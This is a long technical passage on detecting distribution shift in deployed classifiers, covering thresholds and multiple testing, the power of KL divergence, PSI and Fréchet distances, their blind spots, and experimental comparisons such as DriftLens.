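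The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure allows some false alarms in exchange for more power. It sorts the K p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most 0.05 × k/K, and flags the k tests with the smallest p-values. On average, at most 5% of the flagged tests are false alarms, provided the tests are independent or depend on one another in certain positive ways.

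In one of Ba's examples, with 50 tests, the fifth-smallest p-value is 0.0001, the sixth is 0.002 and the seventh is 0.008. Bonferroni uses a threshold of 0.001 and flags five tests. Benjamini–Hochberg compares the sixth value with 0.006 and the seventh with 0.007, so it flags six. Bonferroni is usually good enough for deciding whether anything has changed. Benjamini–Hochberg is more useful when the team wants a list of features to investigate and can accept a few wrong entries.

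Neither correction fits a monitor that runs indefinitely, because there is no final number of tests to divide by. One option, alpha-spending, caps the total chance of a false alarm at, say, 5% and gives each test a share of it, such as 2.5% in the first week, 1.25% in the second, and half as much each week after that. After a few months, however, only a very large shift could trigger an alarm.

Most teams will find it more practical to choose how often they can tolerate a false alarm. If they can tolerate one a year and the test runs hourly, the level for each test should be 1 in 8,760, or about 0.011%. Testing once a day would allow a level of 0.27% and a larger window of data, although an alarm could come up to a day later.

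### Using the history of distances

Treating every window separately also wastes information, since ten slightly high distances in a row are more suspicious than one. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) uses that information by adding up small excesses. In the three-class example, the chi-square statistic averages 2 when there is no shift. Each week the team could subtract 3 from the statistic, add the result to a running total, and reset the total to zero whenever it turns negative. Without a shift, the total tends to fall by 1 a week, so the resets keep it near zero. A mild shift that raises the weekly average to 4 makes the total climb by about 1 a week, even though 4 is below the single-week limit of 5.99. The team has to set the alarm level for the total using simulation or past data. Ba recommends this approach for gradual shifts.

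Ackerman, Dube and Farchi (2020), in *Sequential drift detection in deep learning classifiers*, look for a change in a series of divergences. They average the features of each batch of 16 images and compute a divergence between this average and the average for the training set. After every batch, their method tries every split of the series into "before" and "after", and tests whether the two parts have different distributions. It takes the split with the strongest evidence of a difference and raises an alarm if the test statistic exceeds a threshold that rises over time. The split then gives an estimate of when the shift began.

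The threshold rises as the series grows because there are more possible splits to search. It keeps the chance of a false alarm at α at each step, given that none has happened before. False alarms still accumulate over time, and at α = 0.05 the first comes after 20 batches on average. Ackerman and colleagues note that one false alarm per 100 observations may be far too many, and that a team may need something like one per 5,000 to trust an alarm. That would mean setting α to 0.0002.

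### Correlated data

All the thresholds so far assume independent observations. Images from one patient, frames from one video and messages from one conversation resemble one another, so 1,000 of them contain less information than 1,000 unrelated ones.

Suppose each patient in the three-class example has four X-rays, and the model always gives all four the same class. If the team counts X-rays instead of patients in both datasets, the chi-square statistic is four times as large as it should be. It then exceeds 5.99 by chance about 47% of the time instead of 5%. A permutation test that shuffles individual X-rays has the same problem, because it breaks up the groups of four and makes the shuffled datasets more alike than two real ones would be. The team can avoid this by counting or shuffling whole patients.

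Correlation over time is harder to remove. Random windows from a year of normal data all contain a similar mix of day and night, summer and winter, and routine and emergency cases, while a real window covers only one short period. Real unshifted windows therefore differ from the reference more than random ones do, and a threshold set from random windows is too low. Using past windows of consecutive images solves this, but a year contains only 52 week-long windows, which is too few to estimate a 1% threshold well. A compromise is to build each window from several shorter blocks of consecutive images, such as single days.

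Overlapping windows create another kind of dependence. If an hourly test uses the last 24 hours of data, successive windows share 23 hours of data, and one chance fluctuation can cause alarms all day. An earlier method by Dube and Farchi declared a shift only after five detections. Such a rule protects much less against false alarms when windows overlap.

### How much data a window needs

Power is the chance of an alarm when a given shift is present. With a shift, the chi-square statistic follows a noncentral chi-square distribution, which has a higher mean than the ordinary one. For small shifts, the increase is about nm/(n + m) times the true PSI.

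If the true shares in the X-ray example are those in the window, the true PSI is 0.117, and a reference set and window of 100 predictions each give an alarm only about 57% of the time. Reaching 80%, a common target, takes about 165 predictions in each. With a reference set of 1,000, a window of 90 is enough.

The size of the reference set can also limit detection, because nm/(n + m) is always smaller than n. Detecting a true PSI of 0.01 with 80% power requires nm/(n + m) to be about 963. With 10,000 reference predictions, the window must contain about 1,070 predictions. With 1,000 reference predictions, it must contain about 26,000, and with 900, no window is large enough. Ba also concludes that when the reference set is too small for the shift in question, the only solution is to enlarge it.

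Finer bins can also reduce power because they add noise. In the earlier example of a logit whose mean rises by half a standard deviation, reaching 80% power requires about 100 scores in each sample with four bins and about 130 with ten.

For the Fréchet distance, the simplest way to estimate power is to create shifts. A team can replace 5%, 10% or 20% of the images in normal windows with images from another scanner and count how often the monitor raises an alarm. If the monitor detects a 20% replacement only a third of the time, a month without alarms is weak evidence that nothing has changed. Ba's rule is to draw no conclusion from a lack of alarms unless the power was at least 80% for the smallest shift that matters.

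### Significant but unimportant

A large enough sample makes any difference statistically significant. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a bank whose customers were half men and half women when it built its model. In a later sample of 100,000 customers, 50.5% are men. A test gives a p-value of 0.15%, but du Pisanie and colleagues believe most practitioners would not call this population unstable.

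They suggest adding an effect size, which measures the change without reference to the sample size. For each category, they divide the change in its share by √(p(1 − p)), where p is the old share, and then take a weighted average over the categories. The effect size in this example is 0.01. They recommend treating a change as practically significant once it reaches 0.1, a rule of thumb based on a few simulated portfolios.

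Potgieter and colleagues change the hypothesis instead. Their test raises an alarm only if there is evidence that some category's share has changed by more than a tolerance δ. They take the threshold from the noncentral chi-square distribution for the worst case within that tolerance. In the bank example, if we treat the old shares as exact, the sample size times the sum of (q_i − p_i)²/p_i is 10. The ordinary 5% limit is 3.84, so the ordinary test raises an alarm. If the bank tolerates a change of two percentage points, the limit rises to about 204, and there is no alarm.

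This is an improvement because the bank has to say in advance what size of change it cares about. But Potgieter and colleagues recommend making the tolerance δ proportional to the standard error of a share, which undoes part of that improvement. In their examples, δ is about 4 percentage points for 50 borrowers in five categories and 0.15 points for 10,000 borrowers in 20 categories. With a hundred times as many borrowers in the same categories, δ would be ten times smaller, although the same change in the population would matter just as much. The formula keeps the approximation behind the test accurate, but a team with plenty of data would do better to choose δ based on the consequences of a shift.

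A shift can be statistically significant and still be small. In Ba's example, a banking chatbot sorted 5,000 requests one week and 5,000 the next, and the share of balance enquiries rose from 25% to 33%. The PSI is only 0.036, which counts as little change under the rule of thumb, but the calibrated statistic is about 90, compared with a limit of 9.49. Ba concludes that the rule of thumb is misleading, yet also calls the shift small and not an emergency. Both judgements are reasonable, because the change is real but whether it is large enough to act on is a separate decision. Ba advises reporting the p-value together with the divergence and its confidence interval (here 0.011 to 0.025 nats for the KL divergence), so that readers can judge significance and size separately.

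### Which classes changed

After an alarm, the team can compare each class's term in the PSI to see which classes to look at. In the chatbot example, balance enquiries contribute 61% of the PSI, "other" requests 18%, billing 15% and money transfers 6%. Requests to block a card contribute nothing, because their share was 22% in both weeks. Ba suggests singling out any class that contributes more than 2/r of the total, where r is the number of classes. With five classes the cutoff is 40%, and only balance enquiries exceed it.

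PSI contributions are never negative, so the team has to look at the shares to see whether a class grew or shrank. The individual terms of KL divergence can be positive or negative, but they are hard to interpret because large terms of opposite sign cancel. Replacing each term with q_i ln(q_i/p_i) − q_i + p_i prevents negative terms and leaves the total unchanged, since the added parts sum to zero. In the X-ray example, the contributions become 0.017, 0.006 and 0.039, so the urgent class accounts for 63% of the divergence.

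A class's contribution can be misleading because shares always add up to one. When balance enquiries increase, the shares of other classes fall even if customers send as many of those other requests as before. A class whose share stays the same may therefore have grown. Card-blocking requests contribute zero to PSI because their share of all requests did not change, but they rose from 29% to 33% of requests other than balance enquiries. Comparing raw counts per day, where they are available, avoids this problem.

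### Which part of the Fréchet distance changed

*Performance Drift Detection in Machine Learning as a Service (MLaaS)* calls the two parts of its Fréchet Data Drift Score the mean shift and the covariance shift, and notes that the total can't be smaller than the mean shift. A change that affects every image the same way, such as a brighter scanner, might mainly move the mean. If some images become brighter and others darker, the mean may stay the same while the spread grows. A change in the mix of classes usually affects both, so the split only suggests the cause.

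A team should compare each part with its own null distribution. In the earlier example with 1,024 features and 10,000 unshifted images, the mean part averages about 0.1 and the covariance part about 26. A team that looked only at the raw values would blame the covariance even if the mean part rose to 1, which is ten times its normal value but still less than 4% of the total.

The mean part is a sum over features, but learning that feature 317 contributes most doesn't help much, because latent features have no names. Looking at images is more informative. The team can find the deployment images that lie furthest in the direction from the reference mean to the deployment mean and check what they have in common.

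The Fréchet Data Drift Score also forms part of an alarm that gives more weight to shifts in features that strongly influence predictions. To estimate each feature's influence, the method trains a small decision tree to imitate the monitored model, changes one input feature at a time, and records how much the tree's output changes. Weighting features this way requires a separate distance for each one, as in the paper's formula. However, the paper's algorithm listing multiplies one overall distance by every weight and adds up the results, which only rescales that distance and doesn't emphasize the influential features.

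DriftLens locates a shift by fitting a separate Gaussian to the features of each predicted class and computing a distance for each class. Suppose electric scooters start to appear in front of a street camera whose model has no scooter class. If the model labels most of them as bicycles, the distance for bicycles should rise more than the others. Greco and colleagues point out that estimating a full covariance matrix for every class requires at least as many images per class as features. With 1,024 features and ten classes, every window would need over 10,000 images, so DriftLens first uses principal component analysis to reduce the number of features.

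The number of images in each predicted class also varies from window to window, which brings back the problem of unequal sample sizes. With ten uncorrelated features of variance 1, an unshifted class has an average distance of about 0.38 when the window contains 100 of its images, and 0.75 when it contains 50. If bicycles become rarer, their distance may cross a fixed threshold even though they look the same. Thresholds that depend on the number of images of the class in the window would prevent this.

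The quickest way to find a cause is often to group the data by information that isn't part of the model's input. A hospital can split the window that triggered the alarm by scanner, clinic, software version or time of day, and compute the distance between each group and reference data from the same group. If one clinic stands out, removing its images from the window should bring the overall distance back to normal. Each split adds tests, so searching dozens of groups requires the same correction for multiple testing as searching dozens of features.

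## Shifts that the measures miss, and harmless changes that they flag

A calibrated threshold limits how often chance alone causes an alarm, but it doesn't guarantee that a harmful change will raise the distance or that a harmless one will leave it low.

### When only the labels change

Suppose a chest X-ray model matches radiologists' labels on 95% of images. The radiologists then adopt a new guideline and start labeling a mild finding, present in 20% of images, as abnormal instead of normal. If the model matched the old label on all of these images, it is now wrong about all of them, and its accuracy falls to 75%.

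The distribution of the images and of everything the network computes from them doesn't change, so the true KL divergence and the true Fréchet distance are zero. Any other distance that doesn't use labels is also zero, and a larger window or a better network won't help detect the shift.

Concept shift often occurs with other changes. A second hospital that grades more strictly probably also has different scanners, so a monitor may well raise an alarm there. But the size of the distance will depend on the scanners, so the team can't learn anything about the grading from it.

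The only remedy is to collect labels, though a small random sample can be enough. If accuracy falls from 95% to 90%, about 150 labelled images give an 80% chance of detecting the fall at a 5% false-alarm rate. Detecting a fall to 94% with the same reliability takes about 3,100 labelled images.

### Equal means and covariances

Suppose a feature has a standard normal distribution in the reference data. In deployment, half its values come from a normal distribution centred at 0.9 and half from one centred at −0.9, each with variance 0.19. The overall mean is still 0 and the variance is 0.9² + 0.19 = 1, so the Fréchet distance is zero.

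The change makes values near zero only about a quarter as common as before, as might happen if a clinic stopped sending borderline cases. The KL divergence of deployment from reference is 0.19, larger than the 0.125 for the earlier logit whose mean rose by half a standard deviation. A histogram would show the change clearly, but the Gaussian formula for KL divergence also gives zero because it uses only the means and variances. KID misses the change too, since it compares moments only up to the third, and both distributions are symmetric.

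*Rethinking FID* (Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues, 2024) compared a two-dimensional Gaussian with a mixture of four Gaussians. The experiment moved the four apart in steps while keeping the mixture's overall mean and covariance fixed. The Fréchet distance stayed at 0.0, and so did FID∞, which corrects for sample size but still uses only means and covariances. An MMD with a Gaussian kernel, which depends on every moment, rose from 0 to 244.9 on the paper's scale.

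*What FID Hides* (Chen, 2026) proves that any distribution with some variance has a counterpart with the same mean and covariance but a different shape. In an example with images, an optimiser started from noise and adjusted 512 small images until the mean and covariance of their Inception features were close to those of a reference set of photographs. The images still look like noise, but their FID was 24.7, compared with 58.6 for 512 real photographs held out from the reference set. The noise scored lower because the optimiser had removed the sampling error that real photographs have. An alarm that responds only to large distances would miss these images.

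Exact matches like these take deliberate effort. In ordinary data, a change in shape usually changes the mean or covariance too. But the mean and covariance fully describe a distribution only if it is Gaussian, and real features are far from Gaussian.

In *Evaluating generative networks using Gaussian mixtures of image features*, Luzi, Ortiz Marrero and colleagues (2021) tested each of the 2,048 Inception features for normality on 50,000 photographs, and all of them failed. The departures from normality are large, although with so many images even a trivial one could have made a feature fail. The histograms have a spike near zero because the network sets negative values to zero before it averages them.

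Lee and Lee (2021) measured the kurtosis of Inception features in *TREND*. Kurtosis is high when a distribution has a sharp peak and long tails. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3, while the Inception features averaged 28.6, even with the zeros left out. A few extreme features raise this average, but the median was still 8.5. Changing the network doesn't necessarily solve the problem, since Jayasumana and colleagues found that features from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, also fail normality tests.

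The Fréchet formula still compares means and covariances, and thresholds from shuffled or resampled data remain valid. But the data may have changed even if the distance is low.

Several replacements model the shape of the distribution, and each has a cost:

- **Gaussian mixtures.** Luzi and colleagues fit several Gaussians to each dataset and compute the cheapest way to match them up. On 50,000 images this takes about two minutes longer than FID. The larger problem for monitoring is the amount of data. They use 15 Gaussians for Inception features, so a window of 200 images would leave about 13 images for each Gaussian, whose covariance matrix has 2.1 million distinct numbers.
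- **Separate curves.** Lee and Lee fit a flexible curve to each feature and average the Jensen–Shannon divergences. This needs far less data, but it treats the features as independent and so misses changes in correlation.
- **A density network.** Jeevan, Nixon and Sethi (2024), in *FLD+*, train a network on the reference data to estimate how probable each image's features are, then compare the average log-probabilities of the two datasets. They get stable results with a few hundred images. But the team has to train another network, and averages can cancel out: a few very unusual images among many very typical ones may give a normal average.

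Chen's method combines Gaussian kernels of two widths with a test based on ranked similarities, and sets its threshold by permutation. On CIFAR-10 features with matched means and covariances, FID was 24.5 with 2,000 images in each sample, compared with 24.3 for two real samples. Chen's test detected the difference in all 20 trials. Its main drawback is that it must recompute everything for each permutation.

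### Features that barely respond to the change

Even a perfect comparison of two sets of features can't reveal a change that the features don't capture. Inception learned to sort photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, none of which is "face" or "person".

In *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022) mapped which parts of a generated image affect FID most. In portraits, these parts were usually outside the face, where the network detected a seat belt or a bow tie. In pictures of cats, which unlike human faces have ImageNet classes, they were mostly on the animal.

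They then tried to lower FID without improving the images. They generated 250,000 images and chose 50,000 whose Inception features matched those of the real images in mean and covariance. FID fell by 42% to 72%, depending on the dataset, but the images looked no better. The table shows how much several distances changed for three of the datasets.

| Distance | Faces | Cats | Places |
|---|---|---|---|
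| FID | −66% | −63% | −72% |
| KID | −88% | −88% | −96% |
| Gaussian-kernel MMD, Inception features | −88% | −88% | −95% |
| Fréchet distance, ResNet-50 features | −37% | −42% | −39% |
| Fréchet distance, CLIP features | −4% | −11% | −11% |

The kernel distances fell even more than FID, so replacing the formula doesn't help if the features are the problem. ResNet-50, which was also trained on ImageNet labels, had much of the same weakness. The distance computed with CLIP features barely changed.

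*Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (Stein, Cresswell and colleagues, 2023) compared nine networks for extracting image features, using 207,000 judgements by more than 1,000 people who tried to tell generated images from real ones. Distances based on Inception features didn't correlate strongly with these judgements except on CIFAR-10. ConvNeXt, a newer classifier with more classes, also focused on single objects, as Inception did. DINOv2, which learned from images without labels, did best overall. For any given network, the Fréchet and kernel distances ranked the generators almost identically, so in these comparisons the choice of network mattered much more than the formula.

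The matched-moment examples, which seem to conflict with this, were built so that the formula would miss the difference. Ordinary generators differ in their means and covariances, and many natural shifts probably do too, so choosing the right features is the first priority for most teams.

Jayasumana and colleagues replaced both FID's features and its distance. Their measure, CMMD, applies a Gaussian kernel to CLIP features. When they distorted images step by step, CMMD rose at every step, while FID fell over the first few, wrongly indicating that the images were improving.

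FID is still the most popular measure for image generators, according to *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026), but researchers now often use other networks as well. *The Fault in Our Metrics* (2026) calls using DINOv2 features common practice, and *Unifying Distributional Training for One-Step Visual Generation* (2026) averages normalised Fréchet distances over six networks. A good reason to check more than one network is that a generator trained with Inception-like features did poorly on almost every measure based on CLIP or DINOv2 in *Generate in Reconstruction Space, Match in Semantic Space* (2026).

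*GPIC* (2026) reports that the Fréchet distance on features from DINOv2, a newer network, depends on the network's size and on whether it has registers, which are extra inputs that reduce extreme feature values. A team therefore has to record the exact version it used.

These studies evaluate networks by how well they match human perception, but monitoring has a somewhat different goal. For detecting changes that could affect predictions, the monitored model's own features are still the natural choice. A general network such as DINOv2 can reveal other changes in the images, but using one means running a second network on every image and probably getting more alarms about changes that don't matter.

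A measure can also miss a change because of what it treats as one observation. Bhat and colleagues built two collections of tissue slides with the same image tiles overall, but distributed differently among the slides. A distance computed on all the tiles pooled together doesn't distinguish between the collections. When they used a network that summarises each slide as one vector, the distance rose about 320-fold.

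### Roads and cats

In *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026) looked for changes within a single category. They extracted each image's features with ResNet-50 and a smaller network, MobileNetV2, and scaled the features to add up to one, like probabilities. They then averaged the scaled features over 100 reference images and computed the KL divergence of each new image's scaled features from that average.

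Photographs of Turkish roads consistently diverged more from a reference set of Indian roads than other photographs of Indian roads did. But when the reference set was sleeping cats, the divergences were nearly the same for standing cats as for other sleeping cats. Ponde and colleagues suggest that ImageNet training does little to train a network to separate poses, while the roads differ in vegetation, vehicles and markings.

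That explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't rule out that the features contain information about pose. Each divergence measures how far one image is from the average, not in which direction. Suppose the average pattern over two features is (0.5, 0.5), sleeping cats are evenly split between (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), and standing cats are all at (0.6, 0.4). Every cat then has a divergence of 0.02, although the two groups differ. Comparing the mean features of the two groups would reveal the difference.

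### Small groups and fine detail

A change in a small part of the data is hard to detect because the rest of the data dilutes it. If the share of patients in one class rises from 0.10 to 0.11, there are 100 additional cases among 10,000 patients, but the KL divergence is only 0.0005. Even with a very large reference set, a window needs about 3,600 predictions before this divergence passes the 5% limit. At that size, the monitor would catch the change only about half the time. It would need about 7,300 predictions to catch it 80% of the time.

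Features have the same problem. Suppose 1% of the images come from a new clinic, and one feature is three standard deviations higher in these images. The overall mean of that feature rises by 0.03 and its standard deviation by 0.044, which adds about 0.003 to the Fréchet distance. With 32 standardised features and a window of 1,000 images, sampling variation alone gives a distance of about 0.3. The monitor could therefore miss the shift even if the model were wrong about every patient from the new clinic.

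The team can detect such a shift by comparing the group separately, as it would when looking for the cause of an alarm. Among 100 images from the new clinic, a shift of three standard deviations would be obvious. But the team has to know which images belong to the group and wait until it has enough of them.

If nobody knows about the group, the monitor has to find a small clump somewhere in the feature space. Kaleche (2026), in *How fine a change can moments see?*, works out a limit on how well moments can do this. With the features scaled to lie between −1 and 1, guaranteed detection of a clump of radius ε that contains a share f of the data requires moments of order at least

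N ≥ ln(1/f) / (2ε).

A test based on moments up to order N averages a polynomial of degree N over the data. The test can detect a clump only if the polynomial is much larger inside the clump than elsewhere. Kaleche shows that it can be at most about e^(2Nε) times larger. Because the clump holds only a share f of the data, detecting it requires f × e^(2Nε) to be at least about 1, which gives the formula.

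For a clump with 1% of the data and a radius of 0.1, the formula gives a minimum order of 23. The Fréchet distance uses moments only up to order 2, and KID up to order 3. They may still detect such a clump if it moves the mean, but detection isn't guaranteed. Even using moments up to the minimum order may not be enough. Kaleche constructs a ring whose moments match those of a filled disk up to order four, although the formula's minimum for a hole of that size is about four.

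The limit doesn't apply to Gaussian-kernel tests, because they don't use polynomials. But their performance depends on the kernel's width, which is roughly the distance within which two points count as similar. Kaleche tested this on windows of 200 text embeddings, reducing each window's variety and then restoring its original mean and covariance. The AUC was only 0.60 with the width set to the median distance between points, a common default, but 1.00 with a quarter of that width or less. In a separate experiment with artificial clumps, the best width was typically 1.12 times the clump's radius, though individual estimates ranged from 0.65 to 4.07.

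Jayasumana and colleagues found that the width hardly affected the overall trends of CMMD. The two results are compatible if the changes in generated images are broad, since a broad change should show up at many widths. A monitor that has to catch small clumps can't rely on that, and the size of the clumps isn't known in advance. It can try several widths, as Chen does with one at the median and another at 0.175 times the median, but its threshold then has to account for the choice of width.

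A kurtosis test also reached an AUC of 1.00 on the altered windows, and it took 0.04 milliseconds per window, compared with 1.01 for the kernel test. It failed only when Kaleche optimised the changes to keep the kurtosis the same as well. Its AUC then fell to 0.61, while the kernel test with a well-chosen width still reached 1.00. The kurtosis test is therefore a fast addition to the Fréchet distance for detecting accidental shifts, but the kernel test is worth the extra time if someone may be trying to evade the monitor.

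### Predictions that stay the same

Predicted class shares can stay constant when two changes cancel out, as in the earlier example where more patients were sick but the model detected a smaller share of them.

Comparing features within each predicted class, as DriftLens does, could reveal this. In that example, the share of sick patients among those the model didn't flag rises from 11% to 64%, so this group's features should look very different. The drawback is that each class has fewer images than the whole window.

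Predictions can also look normal when the inputs are unfamiliar. A classifier with a softmax output divides all its probability among the classes it knows, so it can be very confident about an image that belongs to none of them. Doubling every feature doubles the logit, if we ignore the constant that the final layer adds. A logit of 2 gives a probability of 0.88, and a logit of 4 gives 0.98. An unfamiliar image with unusually large features can therefore make the model more confident, and a monitor that checks for falling confidence would miss it.

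Ponde and colleagues tested their networks on microscope images and rangoli, a South Asian decorative art, neither of which is an ImageNet class. The networks assigned these images to many unrelated classes. A window full of such images would probably change the class shares noticeably, but a small number might not. If a window of 1,000 images contains 50 unfamiliar ones and the network spreads them over 50 of its 1,000 classes, each of those classes gains about one image, a change that random sampling could easily produce.

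The features gave a clearer sign, because they varied much more within each unfamiliar category than within cats, dogs or cars. When a large window contains only a few strange images, scoring each image separately may work better than any comparison of whole windows.

### Resizing, compression and software updates

A distance can also rise because of a change in processing unrelated to the patients, the scanners or the content of the images. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues computed the FID of one face generator with two versions of Inception, from the software libraries TensorFlow and PyTorch. They got 5.30 with the first and 3.69 with the second. A monitor that used one version for its reference set and the other for its windows would compare two networks as well as two datasets. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues also cite Parmar and colleagues, who traced the effect of resizing on FID to artefacts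 from the resizing functions in common libraries.

How much a processing change matters depends on the network. Bhat and colleagues altered 1,000 tissue tiles in 25 ways and scored each alteration from 0, for the one that moved a network's features least, to 1, for the one that moved them most. Strong JPEG compression scored 1.00 for Prov-GigaPath, a large pathology network, and 0.25 for Inception. Blur scored 0.13 for Prov-GigaPath and 0.42 for Inception. Rotating the tiles by 90 degrees scored 0.41 and 0.34 respectively, although tissue samples have no correct orientation. A team can run this kind of test on its own network without labels to learn which harmless changes are likely to cause alarms.

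Luzi and colleagues adjusted the pixels of photographs to shift the average Inception features, and FID rose drastically although the images looked the same. For a monitor that uses Inception, this would probably be a false alarm. If the monitored model's own features shifted in this way, the alarm might be justified, because the model's predictions could change too.

To distinguish processing changes from real shifts, a team can keep a fixed set of original images and reprocess them after every software update. The images haven't changed, so any difference in their features must come from the processing. Storing the originals may be difficult with medical data.

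### Changes in class mix

A change in class proportions is a real shift, but it may be expected, and it can produce nearly the same Fréchet distance as a change in the images themselves. Suppose two equally common classes have means of 0 and 4 on some feature, each with variance 1. If the second class grows from 50% to 60% of the data, the overall mean rises by 0.4 and the Fréchet distance is about 0.16. A new scanner that adds 0.4 to the feature in every image also gives a distance of 0.16.

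The two cases are easy to tell apart by measuring the distance within each class, which is zero for the change in proportions and 0.16 for the scanner. But in deployment the true classes are unknown, so the team has to use predicted classes. If the model makes many mistakes, each predicted class is a mixture of true classes, so a change in proportions still affects the distances within it.

The team can also weight the reference images so that their predicted class proportions match the window's. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues similarly selected generated images to match the predicted class counts of real ones, which alone reduced FID by 8% to 11%. Weighting avoids splitting the window into small groups, but it hides label shift, so the team should also compare the class shares directly. Weighting also works badly for rare classes. If a class grows from 0.1% to 5% of the predictions, a reference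 set of 1,000 images has only about one image to represent it.

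## How well the measures detect shift in experiments

The best-known experiments on detecting distribution shift tested neither KL divergence nor the Fréchet distance. Their results still help in choosing what to compare, and one of the tests they used behaves almost exactly like KL divergence computed on predicted classes.

### Classifier outputs and raw pixels

Rabanser and colleagues combined several ways of representing an image with several statistical tests. They used MNIST digits and small CIFAR-10 photographs, and created shifts by adding noise, by rotating, moving or zooming the images, by removing images of one class, or by making adversarial changes (tiny alterations computed to make a classifier fail). Most shifts came in three strengths and affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the images. They ran each test at a 5% significance level.

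The table shows the share of shifts that each combination detected, averaged over all shifts and both datasets. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, taking one number at a time. The untrained autoencoder is a network with random weights that turns each image into 32 numbers.

| Representation | Test | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
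|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted probabilities | KS | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Raw pixels | KS | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Untrained autoencoder | KS | 33% | 56% | 77% |
| Predicted classes | Chi-squared | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Classifier trained to tell the two datasets apart | Binomial | 21% | 51% | 67% |
| Predicted probabilities | MMD | 35% | 50% | not run |
| Untrained autoencoder | MMD | 43% | 61% | not run |

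The chi-squared test on predicted classes is the method tested that is most similar to KL divergence. For small shifts, its statistic is nearly the same as the calibrated PSI or KL divergence of the class proportions, so KL divergence would probably have detected about as many shifts. Using predicted probabilities instead of predicted classes raised the detection rate from 46% to 70% with 1,000 images.

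But that advantage depended on the test. With MMD, the probabilities did worse than the untrained autoencoder, much as they did worse than latent features in the ImageNet experiment by Bar-Shalom and colleagues.

The averages also depend on which shifts the researchers included. The KS test on probabilities caught every shift that left only zeros and distorted some of them, even with 20 images, but it caught only 10% of the faintest noise shifts with 10,000 images. Removing zeros was also hard to detect, with a detection rate of 40% at 1,000 images, but some of these shifts were tiny. Removing a tenth of the zeros lowers their share from about 10% to 9.1%, which no test of class proportions could reliably detect with 10,000 reference images and 1,000 deployment images. This change would add less than 1 to the calibrated KL statistic, which averages 9 without any shift and must exceed 16.9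 to signal a shift at the 5% level.

Bar-Shalom and colleagues built a faster detector from the same kind of information. It sets ten confidence thresholds on reference data and calculates a lower bound on the share of normal images that should exceed each one. It raises an alarm when the shares in a window fall too far below these bounds. With ResNet-50 and windows of 50 images, its AUC was 0.95, compared with 0.87 for the KS test on probabilities. In a simulation with a million reference images, it took less than a millisecond per window, while the KS test took 95 seconds. It reacts only to drops in confidence, so it would miss a shift that makes the model more confident.

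### Repeating the pixel tests

Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, repeated part of the study by Rabanser and colleagues. They ran the KS test on raw pixels and on random combinations of pixels, and they also ran MMD. Their detection rates differed from the originals by 3 to 5 percentage points on average, although two results differed by about 14 points.

The results also differed by dataset, which the original averages had hidden. With 1,000 images, all three tests detected every combined change in images and class proportions on MNIST, but only about 60% on CIFAR-10. Adversarial changes on CIFAR-10 were the hardest to detect. Both KS tests missed all of them, and MMD detected one case in 15 (7%).

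In the original study, the KS test on classifier probabilities caught 83% of adversarial shifts with 1,000 images, averaged over both datasets. Pullu and colleagues did not repeat the tests on classifier outputs, but the two studies together suggest that the test did well because adversarial changes are designed to alter the classifier's output, even though they barely alter the distribution of each pixel. Adversarial shifts are therefore a favourable case for monitoring outputs, and a poor guide to shifts that do not change the outputs.

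The same paper tested KL divergence, Jensen–Shannon divergence and PSI on 20 artificial data streams. In these streams, the relation between features and labels changes at known moments while the features keep their distribution. The three measures were computed one column at a time and missed every change in four of the five families of streams. MMD and several other tests detected all of these changes because they compared the features and labels jointly. In the fifth family, the generator happened to change the distribution of a single column as well, and the three measures detected that.

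This failure comes from comparing columns separately. It doesn't show that MMD is better than KL, because a KL divergence between the joint distributions of features and labels would also have been positive. A monitor that ran the joint tests with the model's predictions in place of labels would not detect the shift, since a frozen model always maps the same input to the same prediction.

Pullu and colleagues then added an artificial label to a table of 137.5 million rows from the online retailer Trendyol and changed how that label depended on the features. KS tests raised an alarm at every position in the data, with or without a shift, so their 100% detection rate was not evidence that they could detect the change. The researchers traced these alarms to identifier-like columns combined with the way they sampled the rows. A fast version of MMD, with a threshold set on unshifted data, caught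 80.4% of the stronger shifts and raised false alarms 3.2% of the time.

The sliced Wasserstein distance averages one-dimensional transport distances over random directions, so it is related to the Fréchet distance. It tracked the stronger shifts almost as well as MMD, and its fixed threshold gave about 10% false alarms. Neither measure was reliable when the shift changed fewer than 0.6% of the labels.

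### DriftLens, a detector built on the Fréchet distance

DriftLens is a complete monitor that was tested on text, images and speech. Its offline phase fits the reference Gaussians and sets the thresholds as described earlier, here with 10,000 random windows and a target of 1% false alarms. For each new window, its online phase computes one Fréchet distance for the whole window and one for each predicted class. Most experiments used 150 principal components for the whole window and 75 for each class.

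Greco and colleagues tested it in 17 cases, each pairing a dataset with a network. In 13, the shift was a class the model had never seen, such as photographs of the sea given to a classifier of forests, glaciers, mountains, buildings and streets. The other four used blurred images, faces from ethnic groups missing from the training data, unfamiliar English accents, and biographies in which the usual genders of nurses and other professionals were reversed. The shifted items made up 5% to 20% of a window, except in the blur case, where the percentage was the share of pixels blurred.

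The comparison methods were MMD, the KS test, the Cramér–von Mises test (which adds up the gaps between cumulative distributions instead of taking the largest) and a test based on differences in density. All four used latent features and the default settings of the Alibi Detect software library. The score was the harmonic mean of the share of unshifted windows without an alarm and the share of shifted windows with one, so a detector that always raises an alarm scores zero.

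In the 2025 journal version, Greco and colleagues report that DriftLens did best in 15 of the 17 cases. MMD did best in the other two, which involved blurred photographs and pictures of trucks given to an older network, VGG16.

Part of this advantage comes from DriftLens's thresholds, which account for the usual difference between training data and new data. The other methods used training data as their reference without allowing for this difference. On 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online discussions, the KS and Cramér–von Mises tests flagged every unshifted window when the classifier was BERT, a common language model. A better reference set might have prevented these false alarms without any change to the tests.

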